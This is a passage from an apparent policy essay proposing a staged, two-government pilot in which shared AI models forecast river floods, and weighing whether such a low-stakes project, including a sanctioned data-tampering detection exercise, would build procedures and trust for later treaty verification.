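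The stakes rise after 100 storms without a serious failure, when each government adds the record of water releases from one large dam. This is the first stage at which either has much reason to cheat, because the releases reveal how the dam operates. If that goes well for a year, the models could start reading inspection reports on sites that both governments already know. Success with rivers would justify trying the models on this new task, but it would not count toward their record on it.

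The project expires after two years unless both governments renew it, so either can leave without publicly withdrawing. If an unrelated dispute interrupts the project, each team keeps forecasting its own country's rivers and saves the files so that the teams can compare them when contact resumes.

### Would a harmless project teach anything?

A sceptic could object that this pilot avoids every hard question. Neither government has much reason to cheat about rainfall, and forecasting floods is very different from checking a missile site.

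Supporters can reply that the pilot tests procedures. The two bureaucracies would find out whether they can freeze a model, prove that their copies match, deliver data on time and agree that a forecast has failed. A treaty tool would need all of this. If officials spent six months arguing over whether a late gauge reading broke the rules, they would learn, with little at stake, that they were not ready to handle a dispute about a missile.

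The teams could also test how well they detect cheating. Each government would be allowed to secretly falsify 20 readings a year in a copy of the data that no warning service uses, but would first have to deposit a sealed list of the changes. The other team would try to find them. If it found 15, the procedure would probably catch between about half and nine-tenths of similar tampering. Both governments would then have a better idea of how strongly a year without detected cheating suggests that there was none.

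This reply seems right about procedures, which is reason enough to run a cheap pilot. It does not answer the sceptic's point about trusting the other government, because cheating with permission reveals nothing about anyone's intentions. The dam records would be a better test of intentions. A government that refused to share them after two good years would at least have shown the limits of its willingness to cooperate.
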